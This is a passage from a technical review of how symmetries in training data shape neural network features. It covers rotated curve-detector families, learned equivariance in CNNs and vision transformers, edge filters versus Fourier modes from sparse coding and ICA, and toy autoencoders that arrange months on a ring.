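In the real network, each entry of the table is a small grid of weights, and the grid also rotates from one detector to the next. Olah and colleagues chose these eight detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, so the example does not show how close to circulant the weights are in a typical family. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes curve detectors built by hand using the ideas behind the learned circuit, which approximated the learned detectors across a range of orientations and radii.

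### From a family to an invariant detector

A later unit can become invariant by adding a family's outputs with equal weights. In the example, the sum after the ReLU is 0.82 for a curve in any of the four directions, because rotating the image only reorders the terms.

The ReLU is essential here. Before it, the four outputs add up to zero for any input, because each column of W adds up to zero. In general, adding detectors without a nonlinearity averages their templates, and the average of a left-facing dog and a right-facing dog is a poor template for either. With the nonlinearity, the sum works roughly like a logical "or", so the later unit responds when any of the detectors does.

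In InceptionV1, separate units respond to left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and a later unit combines them to detect heads facing either way. Schubert and colleagues found that boundary detectors in mixed3b receive similar weights from high-low frequency detectors with opposite orientations, so the boundary detectors respond to a change of texture whichever side has the finer texture.

The reverse step builds a family of rotated features from units that respond regardless of orientation. The high-low frequency detectors all take input from the same two groups of earlier units, one for fine texture and one for smooth texture. Each detector combines these inputs in the same spatial pattern, rotated to a different angle.

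### Which symmetries photographs have

The data may explain these families, though the argument is informal. If curves are equally common and informative at every orientation, a detector would be equally useful at any of them. A second detector at the same orientation would add less than one at a new orientation, so training should spread the detectors across orientations.

This argument is weaker than the derivation for the months, because rotation symmetry in the data implies only that rotating every filter of a good network gives another equally good network. It does not imply that any single network contains all the rotated copies.

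The symmetry of photographs also depends on how much of the image a detector covers. A small patch can contain an edge or a curve at almost any angle, because objects have outlines in all directions and appear in many poses. Whole scenes have a top and a bottom, because gravity sets which way is down and photographers usually hold their cameras level. But they have no preferred left or right; dogs, for example, presumably face each way about equally often. Training programs also commonly flip images from left to right at random, which makes the mirror symmetry exact.

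We should therefore expect rotated families among detectors of small patterns and mirrored pairs among detectors of larger ones. Olah and colleagues found this change between the early and middle layers. However, their observations do not show how much of the mirroring comes from natural scenes and how much from flipped training images.

### What increases learned equivariance

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, tested directly whether rotated data produce rotated copies of features. They trained a small convolutional network on three versions of a dataset of handwritten digits from six classes. The first had upright digits, and the second had digits rotated by random multiples of 90 degrees. The third also had rotated digits, but the network had to report the rotation as well as the digit. For each channel (the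 map of one unit's responses across the image), they rotated the input and looked for the channel whose rotated map correlated best with the new response.

In the early and middle layers, all three networks scored similarly, and much higher for equivariance than for invariance. The networks had therefore learned rotated copies of features in separate channels, even when every digit was upright. Bruintjes and colleagues conclude that adding rotation to the task does not significantly affect the intermediate layers.

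The data explanation may still hold despite this result, because upright digits already contain strokes in many directions, so the small patches may have been roughly symmetric in all three versions. The symmetry could also come from the random starting weights, which favour no direction. Choosing the best match among many channels also guarantees some similarity by chance.

According to the same study, data augmentation, smaller models and convolution increase equivariance. Random crops and a mixture of random distortions made a network trained on small photographs more equivariant under translation from the middle layers onwards, but horizontal flips had no significant effect. The researchers did not measure equivariance under reflection, which flips should affect most. Wider networks were less equivariant under translation in their intermediate layers, perhaps because they did not have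 to compress their representations as much.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, came to a different conclusion about size. They rotated or shifted the input by a tiny amount t, applied the network f, undid the change in the output, and measured how fast the result varied:

Lf(x) = d/dt [R₋ₜ f(Rₜx)] at t = 0

Here Rₜ is the rotation or shift by t. Class scores have no rotation or shift to undo, so Lf is the rate at which they change with t. The error is the squared length of Lf, divided by the number of outputs and averaged over images. It is zero for a perfectly equivariant network.

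Across 410 image classifiers, more accurate models had smaller translation errors. Convolutional networks and vision transformers of equal accuracy did not differ significantly in this error. Gruver and colleagues attribute smaller errors more to model size, the amount of data and the training recipe than to architecture. In their case studies, each of these three factors reduced the error more than a blurring layer designed to reduce it. One improved recipe relied on blending training images, which has no obvious connection with symmetry.

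The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Gruver and colleagues measured mainly the end of the network. Bruintjes and colleagues found that wider networks were about equally invariant there, though less equivariant in their middle layers. A large network can give stable answers for transformed images even if its intermediate units don't form families of transformed copies.

Gruver and colleagues also traced much of the remaining error to aliasing. A ReLU puts sharp corners into a smooth pattern, and the pixel grid cannot represent such fine detail correctly. The detail reappears as a false, coarser pattern, which moves by the wrong amount when the image moves, so even the translation symmetry of convolutional networks is only approximate for shifts smaller than a pixel. All the models were less equivariant on new images than on their training images, and less still on medical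 images unlike anything in the training data.

Two later studies measured the symmetry of internal features more directly. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) trained a sparse dictionary on the mixed3b layer. The dictionary had to predict the activations for 32 versions of an image (16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip) from the activations for the original. Its features formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had identified by hand. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature did so after half a turn.

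The clustering is partly a product of the method, because Gorton measured the similarity of two features after applying the transformation that made them most alike. Gorton attributes the families to symmetries in the natural world, but the experiment does not test this explanation because it covered only one trained network.

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained two small autoencoders, one convolutional and one fully connected, to compress and rebuild synthetic images of simple shapes. They fitted a single matrix M to the 256 numbers in the middle layer, so that applying M once, twice or three times would predict the effect of one, two or three quarter turns of the image. The predictions had an R² of 0.987. Predicting no change gave an R² of 0.05 for the convolutional model and 0.49 for the fully connected one.

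These representations are therefore very close to equivariant, but the networks may not contain rotated copies of units. Rotating an image is a linear operation on its pixels, and an autoencoder has to preserve the orientation of shapes to rebuild them, so even a compressed code without feature families could pass the test. Erdogan and Lucic assume the symmetry of the images and do not compare possible causes.

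### Vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and treats them as tokens, so its architecture imposes even less symmetry than convolution does. Bruintjes and colleagues found that a vision transformer had less rotation equivariance than convolutional networks in its intermediate layers, but more than any other model at the end of the network. Its early layers, like those of the other networks, were more equivariant than invariant, which suggests that they also contain rotated copies of the same feature.

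With enough data, transformers can learn rotation invariance well. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on digits rotated by any angle, and its error rate was 1.14 per cent. Networks with built-in rotation symmetry had error rates between 0.68 and 2.28 per cent. Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2026) studied image matching, where a system finds the same points in two photographs. In *Who Handles Orientation?*, they found that more training data substantially improved performance on rotated images. At large scale, training for rotation invariance did not hurt performance on upright images.

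Built-in symmetry still seems to help when data are scarce. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) reports preliminary results in which built-in symmetry improved the accuracy of transformers trained on small sets of aerial photographs. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) tested VMamba, a different non-convolutional design, on 100 ImageNet categories. Training it on images rotated by up to 180 degrees in either direction lowered its accuracy on upright images from 87.96 to 86.50 per cent, and accuracy still varied between 85.00 and 86.50 per cent across the four quarter-turn orientations. A version with built-in symmetry stayed between 88.44 and 88.58 per cent across the same orientations.

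Attention may make some symmetries easier to learn than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes, where each token was the coordinates of one point. Before normalisation, the attention score between points xᵢ and xⱼ is proportional to xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the scores are proportional to the Gram matrix of the points, which stays the same when the shape is rotated or reflected.

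With 16 rotated copies of each training shape, the attention patterns for new shapes stayed almost the same under rotation. The transformers had much more trouble learning invariance to transformations that change angles, such as shearing. So augmentation supplies the symmetry, but the architecture affects how much augmentation a network needs. This mechanism does not carry over directly to photographs, because rotating a photograph rearranges the pixels within each patch rather than simply rotating a vector of coordinates.

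### How many members a family has

Ten evenly spaced curve detectors would be 36 degrees apart. Each one responds to curves up to about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, so neighbours' ranges would overlap and the ten would cover the whole circle. If the ranges were narrower, covering the circle would take more detectors. Rotation symmetry does not determine how wide the ranges are, so it does not predict the number ten.

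The count also depends on how researchers divide the activations into features. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to mixed3b and found additional curve features at orientations where no single unit responds. One "double curve" unit, which responds to curves in two very different directions, split mainly into two single-curve features and a smaller double one. The double feature shrank as Gorton strengthened the penalty for using many features at once.

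Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, went further and replaced single directions with blocks of up to 16 dimensions. One block responded to curves of every orientation, and its activity traced a closed loop as the curve turned. Waves with one, two and three cycles per turn accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The loop therefore resembles the one for the months, with the slowest wave largest. (As with horseshoes, any smoothly changing response would tend to give this order.)

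Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate features are an artefact of sparse autoencoders and that the network contains one continuous curve manifold. This is convincing for the autoencoder features, because their number depends on the dictionary's size and settings. The ten units are harder to dismiss as artefacts, because the network applies its ReLU to each unit separately, so individual units matter in a way that arbitrary directions do not.

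### Uneven spacing

Gravity makes horizontal and vertical edges more common than slanted ones, and buildings add to the imbalance. If the frequency of an orientation affects how well a network represents it, a family of rotated features should be more sensitive near horizontal and vertical.

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (2022) by slowly turning striped patches and measuring how much each layer's activations changed. Two convolutional networks and vision transformers were all most sensitive to changes in angle near horizontal and vertical, while untrained networks did not show this pattern. In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics* (2021), Henderson and Serences had also attributed this kind of bias to training images.

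When Benjamin and colleagues trained networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees, sensitivity fell near horizontal and vertical and rose near the diagonals, but the pattern did not rotate by the full 45 degrees. The researchers traced part of the remaining preference for horizontal and vertical to pooling layers, which combine overlapping regions of a rectangular grid. The pixel grid is exactly symmetric only under quarter turns and certain reflections, so it can favour horizontal and vertical whatever the images contain.

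Colour provides a cleaner test because the pixel grid has no preferred hue. Networks were more sensitive to the hues that were more common in ImageNet, and shifting every hue in the training images by 90 degrees around the colour wheel shifted the sensitivity to match. Benjamin and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear network, in which gradient descent learns common features first. If training stops before the network has fully learned the rare features, it remains more sensitive to the common ones.

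A family of features may still be uneven when one property of the training data is uniform. The motion-detecting network in *But Still It Moves* developed uneven preferences for direction, although the images it was trained on moved equally often in every direction. The paper attributes the unevenness to the statistics of the still images that were set in motion.

A layer can be more sensitive at some angle because it has more units there or because their responses are steeper, so its sensitivity does not determine how its units are spaced. The spacing is less predictable. Cammarata and colleagues found two large gaps among the ten curve detectors on one side of the circle of orientations and smaller gaps on the other. The double-curve units and the extra autoencoder features partly fill these gaps, so the layer as a whole is more evenly spaced than its ten best-known units. Schubert and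 colleagues found that the exact orientations of high-low frequency detectors varied slightly between networks, although every family covered the full circle. Image statistics can therefore explain why a network needs detectors at all orientations and where it should be most sensitive, but the exact angles may depend on the architecture or the random starting weights.

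## Image filters: waves or local edge detectors from the same translation symmetry

Rotation symmetry may explain why edge detectors come in rotated families, but not why each detector responds to only a small part of the image. The statistics of photographs, like those of the months, are nearly translation symmetric, so the derivation for the months seems to imply that the natural components of an image are waves that cross all of it. Some methods do extract such waves from photographs, while others extract small edge detectors from the same photographs.

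### Principal components of image patches

Researchers usually cut photographs into small square patches and treat each patch as a list of pixel brightnesses. The covariance matrix records how each pair of pixels varies together. Neighbouring pixels have a correlation of about 0.9, and correlations fall with distance. Its eigenvectors, which are the principal components of the patches, match sine and cosine waves, and the slowest ones come first because natural images have the most power at low frequencies. (The match is only approximate because a patch, like a timeline, has ends.)

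The later components are poorly defined because many of the higher-frequency waves have almost the same variance, and any mixture of waves with equal variance is an equally good component. In patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the hundredth component looks different for each new sample of patches.

The components also have nothing to do with edges. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, report that random noise with the same power at each frequency as natural images gives components that look identical. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, explain this in terms of phase, which is the position of a wave's peaks. For example, a pattern of sharp black and white stripes is the sum

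sin x + ⅓ sin 3x + ⅕ sin 5x + …

All these waves rise through zero together at x = 0, which makes a sharp edge there. Sliding each wave sideways by a random amount destroys the edge but leaves the power at each frequency the same. Pair correlations depend only on that power, so a method that uses only pair correlations cannot distinguish the stripes from the scrambled pattern.

### Local filters from the same covariance

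However, pair correlations do not force a method to use waves. Let C be the covariance matrix and let each row of a matrix W be a filter, so that the outputs for an image x are Wx. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, point out that the outputs are uncorrelated, with variance 1, whenever

WᵀW = C⁻¹

This equation has many solutions, because rotating the outputs of one solution gives another. In a patch of two pixels, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.6 between them, swapping the pixels leaves the covariance unchanged. This is the two-pixel version of translation symmetry. The table shows two solutions for this patch.

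| Method | One filter | The other filter |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled principal components | 0.56x₁ + 0.56x₂ | 1.12x₁ − 1.12x₂ |
| Symmetric whitening | 1.19x₁ − 0.40x₂ | −0.40x₁ + 1.19x₂ |

The principal components are a constant wave and an alternating wave, both covering the whole patch. Symmetric whitening requires W to equal its own transpose. It gives each pixel its own filter, which subtracts some of the neighbouring pixel. On real patches, these filters are small spots with a surround of the opposite sign. Principal component analysis produces waves because it also requires the filters to be orthogonal.

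These two codes have the same Gram matrix, because a rotation and a mirror flip turn the outputs of one into those of the other. For instance, the image with brightnesses 1 and 0 has a squared length of 1.56 in both codes. The choice between waves and local filters therefore doesn't affect the representation geometry at this stage, but it does change the individual units, so it matters for any network that applies a nonlinearity to each unit separately.

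### Sparse coding and independent components

Spots are not edge detectors. To get those, a method has to use more than pair correlations. Olshausen and Field described each patch as a weighted sum of patterns, I = Σ aᵢφᵢ, and looked for patterns φᵢ that minimise

(squared reconstruction error) + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

where λ and σ are constants and S is a penalty such as the absolute value. The penalty favours sparse codes, in which few coefficients are far from zero. For example, the coefficient pairs (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but with σ = 1 their penalties are 1 and 1.42. For each patch, the algorithm finds the best coefficients, and it then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the average cost.

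Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes. Almost all the patterns became local and oriented, and only the low-frequency ones stayed spread out.

The sparseness penalty does not itself favour local patterns. In tests on artificial images, the algorithm recovered single pixels when the images were made from a few active pixels, and gratings (waves across the whole patch) when they were made from a few active gratings. With a complete set of gratings of equal variance, both kinds of image have uncorrelated pixels and therefore the same covariance. The difference between the learned codes must then come from higher-order structure, meaning statistics that involve more than two pixels at a time.

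Bell and Sejnowski reached a similar result with independent component analysis (ICA). ICA selects the solution of WᵀW = C⁻¹ whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Independence is a much stronger requirement than zero correlation, except for Gaussian data, where uncorrelated outputs are already independent and ICA cannot distinguish between the solutions. Bell and Sejnowski applied ICA to 17,595 patches from four natural scenes, after whitening the patches to remove pairwise correlations. The resulting filters included many local, oriented edge detectors. Training without whitening gave similar filters but took much longer.

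*Natural Image Coding in V1* found that the distinctive shape of ICA filters brings no clear advantage in reducing redundancy. This is evidence against the explanation that edge detectors are local because local filters are more efficient. An objective can still decisively select local filters even if other filters score nearly as well on it.

### Changing the edges but not the covariance

Sparse coding and ICA explicitly favour sparse or independent outputs, but an ordinary classifier does not. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) tested whether the data alone could make a classifier's filters local. They used a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 100 units, so the architecture did not favour local filters or copies of the same filter at different positions.

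The artificial images were 28 by 28 pixels and had exact translation symmetry. Each image started as a smooth Gaussian random pattern z that wrapped around at the edges. Each pixel's final value was an S-shaped function of gz, where g is the gain. With a small gain, the image stays almost Gaussian. With a large gain, most pixels end up near one of two extreme values, which creates regions with sharp edges. The network had to distinguish images with a correlation length of 2.8 pixels from those with a correlation length of 5.6 pixels.

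For the control, Ingrosso and Goldt drew Gaussian images with the same covariance as the sharp-edged images in each class. They matched the covariance after applying the S-shaped function, so the two datasets had the same pair correlations and differed only in higher-order structure.

To measure how local a filter is, they used the inverse participation ratio of its weights:

IPR = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

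A filter with one nonzero weight scores 1. A single wave across all 784 pixels scores about 0.002.

The network trained on sharp-edged images classified more than 98 per cent correctly. About half its hidden units developed local filters, and the other half became sums of a few high-frequency waves. The network trained on Gaussian images was only slightly less accurate, but none of its filters became local. They all used waves, half to detect long correlations and half to detect short ones.

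This is strong evidence that higher-order structure causes the filters to become local, because the architecture, the task and the pair correlations stayed the same. The local filters were at different positions and together covered the image. A full set of shifted copies has the translation symmetry of the data, even though a single local filter does not. The filters closely resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

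### Why the waves stop being independent

Ingrosso and Goldt explained the result with a single neuron whose activation function is a cubic polynomial. Its weights w change at the rate

dw/dt = ½ Σ (c₂ + c₄q) Cw + ½ c₄ Σ K(w, w, w)

where the sums run over the two classes. C is the covariance of a class, q = wᵀCw, and c₂ and c₄ are numbers that do not depend on w. K is the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the four-pixel statistics that pair correlations do not account for. It is zero for Gaussian data.

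Without K, each wave in w grows or shrinks at its own rate, because waves are eigenvectors of both covariance matrices. Training can stop only when every wave has either vanished or reached a growth rate of zero. The rates depend on two adjustable numbers, the values of q for the two classes, so only a few frequencies can have a rate of zero at once. The final filter is therefore a sum of a few waves.

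The K term multiplies weights together, so waves of different frequencies affect each other's growth and can line up to form a bump. When Ingrosso and Goldt solved the equation with this term, the filter became more local as the gain increased. Without the K term, the filter never became local, even for images with sharp edges.

They also split K into simple components, much as one splits a covariance matrix into eigenvectors. For sharp-edged images, the leading components were local bumps about as wide as the learned filters. K has the same translation symmetry as the covariance matrix, so this symmetry alone does not guarantee that a statistic's components are waves.

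Early in training, the error was the same on both datasets, and a theory that treats all images as Gaussian predicted it correctly. The theory failed when the filters began to localise. The main experiments kept the output weights fixed. When those weights were trained too, local filters appeared early but later acquired an oscillating component, so the local solution may be only a stage in training.

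### Which images make filters local

Sharp edges are one kind of non-Gaussian structure, and not all kinds have the same effect. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived an equation for the early training of a single ReLU neuron on the same kind of task:

(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, τ sets the time scale, and φ is a function applied to each entry separately. Higher-order statistics enter only through φ, which depends on the distribution of a single pixel's values. If φ rises faster than linearly, large weights grow faster than their neighbours and a bump forms. If it rises more slowly, the weights even out or oscillate.

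To a first approximation, the shape of φ depends on the excess kurtosis of the pixel values. For values with mean zero, this is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian. Pixels that are always 1 or −1 have an average fourth power and a variance of 1, so their excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. Lufkin and colleagues predicted that sufficiently negative excess kurtosis makes filters local and that sufficiently positive excess kurtosis prevents them from becoming local.

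In simulations with two families of artificial data, the IPR was close to 1 when excess kurtosis was clearly negative and nearly 0 when it was positive. The results hardly varied across 30 sets of starting weights, although the weights did affect where the filter formed. The equation predicted the filter's exact peak in 26 of 28 runs. In networks with ten hidden units, the filters were local at an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and looked like slow waves at 3.28.

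Lufkin and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the neuron's final weights are sinusoids when the data have an elliptical distribution, meaning that the surfaces of equal probability are ellipsoids. Such data can be non-Gaussian. For example, multiplying each Gaussian image by a random contrast makes the pixel values non-Gaussian without creating edges. In simulations, the weights became sinusoids even for an elliptical distribution with infinite kurtosis.

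The kurtosis rule applies to this network and task, not to images in general. ICA learned local filters from data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, because it selects non-Gaussian outputs whether their kurtosis is positive or negative. The networks' local filters also have no preferred orientation, so they are blobs rather than edge detectors. Neither Lufkin and colleagues nor Ingrosso and Goldt trained networks on photographs, and Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks trained to classify real images do not develop convolutional structure without special techniques. However, Olah and colleagues report similar edge detectors at many positions in such a network, which suggests that the absence of convolutional structure may be a matter of degree.

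### Waves from contrastive learning

Training on real photographs can also produce waves. In contrastive learning, a network receives altered copies of unlabelled images, called augmentations. It learns to give copies of the same image similar representations and to spread the representations of different images apart. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) calculates the best representation for a simplified version of the usual loss.

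Their basic augmentations shift the image with wrap-around, change its brightness and contrast, and blur it by removing all frequencies above a cut-off. They proved that, for these augmentations, an optimal representation with K dimensions measures the image's power at K different nonzero frequencies below the cut-off. It divides each power by its average over the dataset, then rescales the vector to length 1.

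The proof covers the two parts of the loss separately. Shifting an image changes the phase of each wave but not its power, and the rescaling cancels changes in contrast, so all copies of an image get the same representation. In large images with translation-symmetric statistics, the strengths of different waves are approximately independent. Dividing by the average power gives the strengths equal variance, which spreads the representations as evenly as the loss requires.

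Any K allowed frequencies satisfy this argument equally well. A representation that measures slow waves and one that measures fast waves can both be optimal, although they generally have different Gram matrices. The symmetry of the data and the objective together therefore do not determine the representation geometry. This ambiguity is more serious than the one between principal components and symmetric whitening, where the Gram matrix stays the same.

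Torralba and Weiss found that gradient descent affects which frequencies a network learns. They trained a convolutional network with one layer of filters on small photographs, and the filters moved to higher frequencies as training continued. The representation became more useful for object recognition until around 100 passes through the data, then less useful, while the loss kept falling. This experiment used ordinary crops, which bring new pixels into view, so the filters may have moved to frequencies with a slightly lower loss rather than between equally good solutions.

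More demanding augmentations can remove some of the ambiguity. Augmentations that add noise make low-power frequencies unreliable, while the pressure to spread representations out favours sensitivity to those frequencies. In the calculation, these two effects balance at a band of middle frequencies, whose position depends on the power spectrum of the images and the amount of noise.

In experiments on three sets of photographs and several kinds of artificial image, the filters converged to waves for a wide range of simple augmentations. But a stronger set of augmentations, like those in state-of-the-art systems, produced much more local filters. This set included crops of varying size and shape, horizontal flips and nonlinear changes of colour. Torralba and Weiss suggest that local filters change less under such augmentations, but they have no proof.

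The networks also learned waves from centred photographs of faces, which are far from translation symmetric. The architecture averages each filter's output over all positions, so the network can make little use of where things are in the image. Waves in a trained network therefore do not prove that its training data were symmetric.

### From symmetric data to Fourier modes

As with rotated filters, symmetry in the data guarantees only that shifting a good solution gives another good solution, provided that the architecture and the objective treat all positions alike. Both waves and local filters are consistent with this. Concluding that the features are Fourier modes requires a further premise about how learning uses the data. For principal components, the premise is that only pair correlations matter and that the filters are orthogonal, while for the contrastive result it is that the augmentations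 leave the power at each frequency nearly unchanged.

The derivation for word embeddings makes this kind of assumption, since its idealised loss depends on the text only through pair counts. Its claim is about the Gram matrix, which is the same whether or not any single coordinate is a wave. Language models and image classifiers can learn from higher-order structure, so the assumption may fail for them even when the data have the symmetry.

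To find out whether a network's units are waves or local filters, one has to examine the units themselves, because their principal components can be waves in either case. Suppose identical local detectors sit at equal intervals around a ring, and we record their responses to a spot at each of those positions. The Gram matrix of the responses is circulant, so their principal components are waves even though every detector is local.

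## Circular data in small networks: rings, opposite pairs and tilings

Text and photographs are only roughly symmetric, so when a network trained on them lacks the predicted shape, the data may be the cause. Artificial data can be exactly symmetric, which lets a researcher keep the symmetry fixed while varying the network's width, nonlinearity or training.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, did this with a ring of twelve features, one for each month. To generate a sample, they picked a month, shifted its position in the year by a small random amount, and switched each feature on or off at random, with months near the shifted position more likely to be on. Neighbouring months are therefore often on together, and the covariance matrix is circulant.

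The autoencoders learn to compress the twelve numbers into m dimensions and reconstruct them. The encoder is a matrix W with one column per feature, which maps a sample f to Wf. The decoder is Wᵀ. A linear autoencoder outputs WᵀWf + b, where b is a vector of constants, and a ReLU autoencoder outputs ReLU(WᵀWf + b). WᵀW is the Gram matrix of the twelve feature vectors, which are the columns of W.

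| Dimensions (m) | Linear autoencoder | ReLU autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Projection onto the m largest principal components | Circle, as in the linear case |
| 6 to 10 | Projection onto the m largest principal components | Opposite pairs |
| 12 | Orthogonal vectors | Orthogonal vectors |

The results in the linear column follow from a classical theorem. With two dimensions, the autoencoder projects the months onto the largest components, which are the once-a-year cosine and sine, and the inner product of months i and j is (1/6) cos(2π(i − j)/12). With twelve dimensions, the projection keeps every component, so even the linear autoencoder no longer arranges the months in a circle.

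### Two features in one dimension

The ReLU lets each dimension represent two features. Suppose one feature has the vector 1 and the other −1, so the compressed value is h = f₁ − f₂. Then ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, unless both features are on and cancel. If each feature is independently on 5 per cent of the time, this decoder accounts for about 95 per cent of the variance of each. A linear decoder accounts for at most half, however rare the features are, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Twelve features make six pairs, which is presumably why the ReLU autoencoder switches at six dimensions.

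The switch need not break the shift symmetry. If each month is opposite the one half a year away, the Gram matrix has 1 on the diagonal, −1 for months six apart and 0 elsewhere, so it is still circulant. By the formula for the months, the waves with one, three and five cycles a year then have an eigenvalue of 2, and all the others have 0. The once-a-year circle is still there, but two other planes each carry as much variance, so a plot of the leading components may not show it. When all twelve vectors are orthogonal, every wave has the same eigenvalue. In all three geometries, the waves are eigenvectors because of the shift symmetry, and the width and the ReLU determine their eigenvalues.

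Between these sizes, the solution may not be symmetric. An autoencoder with eight dimensions could store four pairs of months in four dimensions and give each of the remaining four months its own dimension. Its Gram matrix would not be circulant, although shifting the arrangement by a month would give an equally good solution.

### Interference that helps

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so some of their vectors must overlap. Before the ReLU, the rebuilt value of feature i is

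‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ + bᵢ, with the sum over all j other than i

where wᵢ is the vector for feature i and ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is an inner product. The sum is the interference from other features. Earlier toy models mostly used sparse, uncorrelated features, for which interference is noise that the network has to keep small or filter out with the ReLU.

With correlated features, interference can be constructive, meaning that it pushes the output towards the right value. Suppose that the twelve values, after their means are subtracted, follow a single yearly wave exactly. In the two-dimensional circle, ‖wᵢ‖² is 1/6, so each feature supplies a sixth of its own reconstruction. The other eleven supply the remaining five sixths, and the reconstruction is exact. Real features are noisier, but the same holds approximately whenever a few components account for most of the variance.

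The solution that uses constructive interference also has smaller weights. The diagonal entries of a projection onto m dimensions sum to m, so the squared weights of the circular solution also sum to m. Filtering with the ReLU requires each feature's vector to have length about 1, so the squared weights of that solution sum to about d, the number of features. For the months, the sum is 2 for a two-dimensional circle and 12 for six opposite pairs. Weight decay penalises this sum and therefore favours the circle. This comparison doesn't predict the point at which a network switches solutions, and Prieto and colleagues say that they have no complete account of when each one arises.

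### Months in a bag of words

Prieto and colleagues repeated the experiment with English Wikipedia text. They divided it into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words each block contained. A ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions arranged the months in a circle, as did principal component analysis of the raw data.

A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. Two dimensions could not hold that much information about twelve separate words, so the circle must be only the largest part of the months' geometry. The high R² is also weak evidence that the network exploits correlations, because overlapping vectors can still be linearly independent. The word "Christmas" is a more direct test, because the autoencoder rebuilt it with a value of only 0.2 instead of 1 when given that word alone. In 81 per cent of the blocks that contained "Christmas", the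 other words improved its reconstruction. "December" contributed to the reconstruction, but the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled. When words that contributed to the reconstruction appeared without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative constant prevented a false positive.

As the researchers added dimensions, the months became almost orthogonal while the Roman numerals from I to X still had an ordered shape. So word families in the same network can be at different stages of the change from a ring to separate directions. Clusters of related words also faded between 200 and 800 dimensions, and weight decay brought them back. This effect of weight decay supports the argument about squared weights, although it concerns clusters rather than the month circle.

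Networks can learn circles even when their inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with each pair of numbers appearing only once, so no two numbers co-occurred more often than chance would predict. Its embeddings still contained circles. Accuracy was 94 per cent when only the dimensions of those circles were kept, and 3 per cent when they were removed. They attribute these circles to the computation. The addition table does have a shift symmetry, since adding 1 to either input adds 1 to the answer, but that symmetry is in the relation between inputs and answers, not in the statistics of the inputs.

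### A ring of detectors with no fixed starting point

In the autoencoders, the choice between a circle and opposite pairs depends on the number of dimensions. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) study local detectors that tile a ring, meaning that their preferred angles are evenly spaced around it. Even with the number of detectors and the shape of their responses fixed, one can rotate the whole set by any offset φ without making it better or worse, provided all angles are equally common in the data.

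The smallest example has four units with preferred angles φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. Each unit's response is the ReLU of the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the unit's preferred angle. The table gives the responses to stimuli at 0° and 90°.

| Offset φ | Responses to 0° | Responses to 90° | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.97, 0, 0, 0.26 | 0.26, 0.97, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
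| 45° | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

At an offset of φ, the inner product is sin φ cos φ. At an offset of 0, each of the four stimuli at right angles activates its own unit. At an offset of 45 degrees, neighbouring stimuli share a unit.

The output is exact at every offset. Write the stimulus as a point x on a circle and let w₁, w₂, −w₁ and −w₂ be the units' weight vectors. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, a decoder that multiplies each response by its unit's weight vector and adds the results gives

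w₁(w₁·x) + w₂(w₂·x) = x

because w₁ and w₂ have length 1 and are at right angles.

For these four stimuli, the Gram matrix is circulant at every offset, so the formula for the four seasons applies. After centring, the once-around circle always has a radius of 0.71. The alternating height is 0.5 at an offset of 0, so the points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The height shrinks to 0 at an offset of 45 degrees, where the points form a flat square.

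The Gram matrix for the whole ring is not rotationally symmetric. With the detectors fixed, two stimuli 90 degrees apart can have an inner product anywhere from 0 to 0.5, depending on where they lie relative to the detectors. This is called symmetry breaking, because each solution lacks the symmetry of the data, although rotating one solution gives another.

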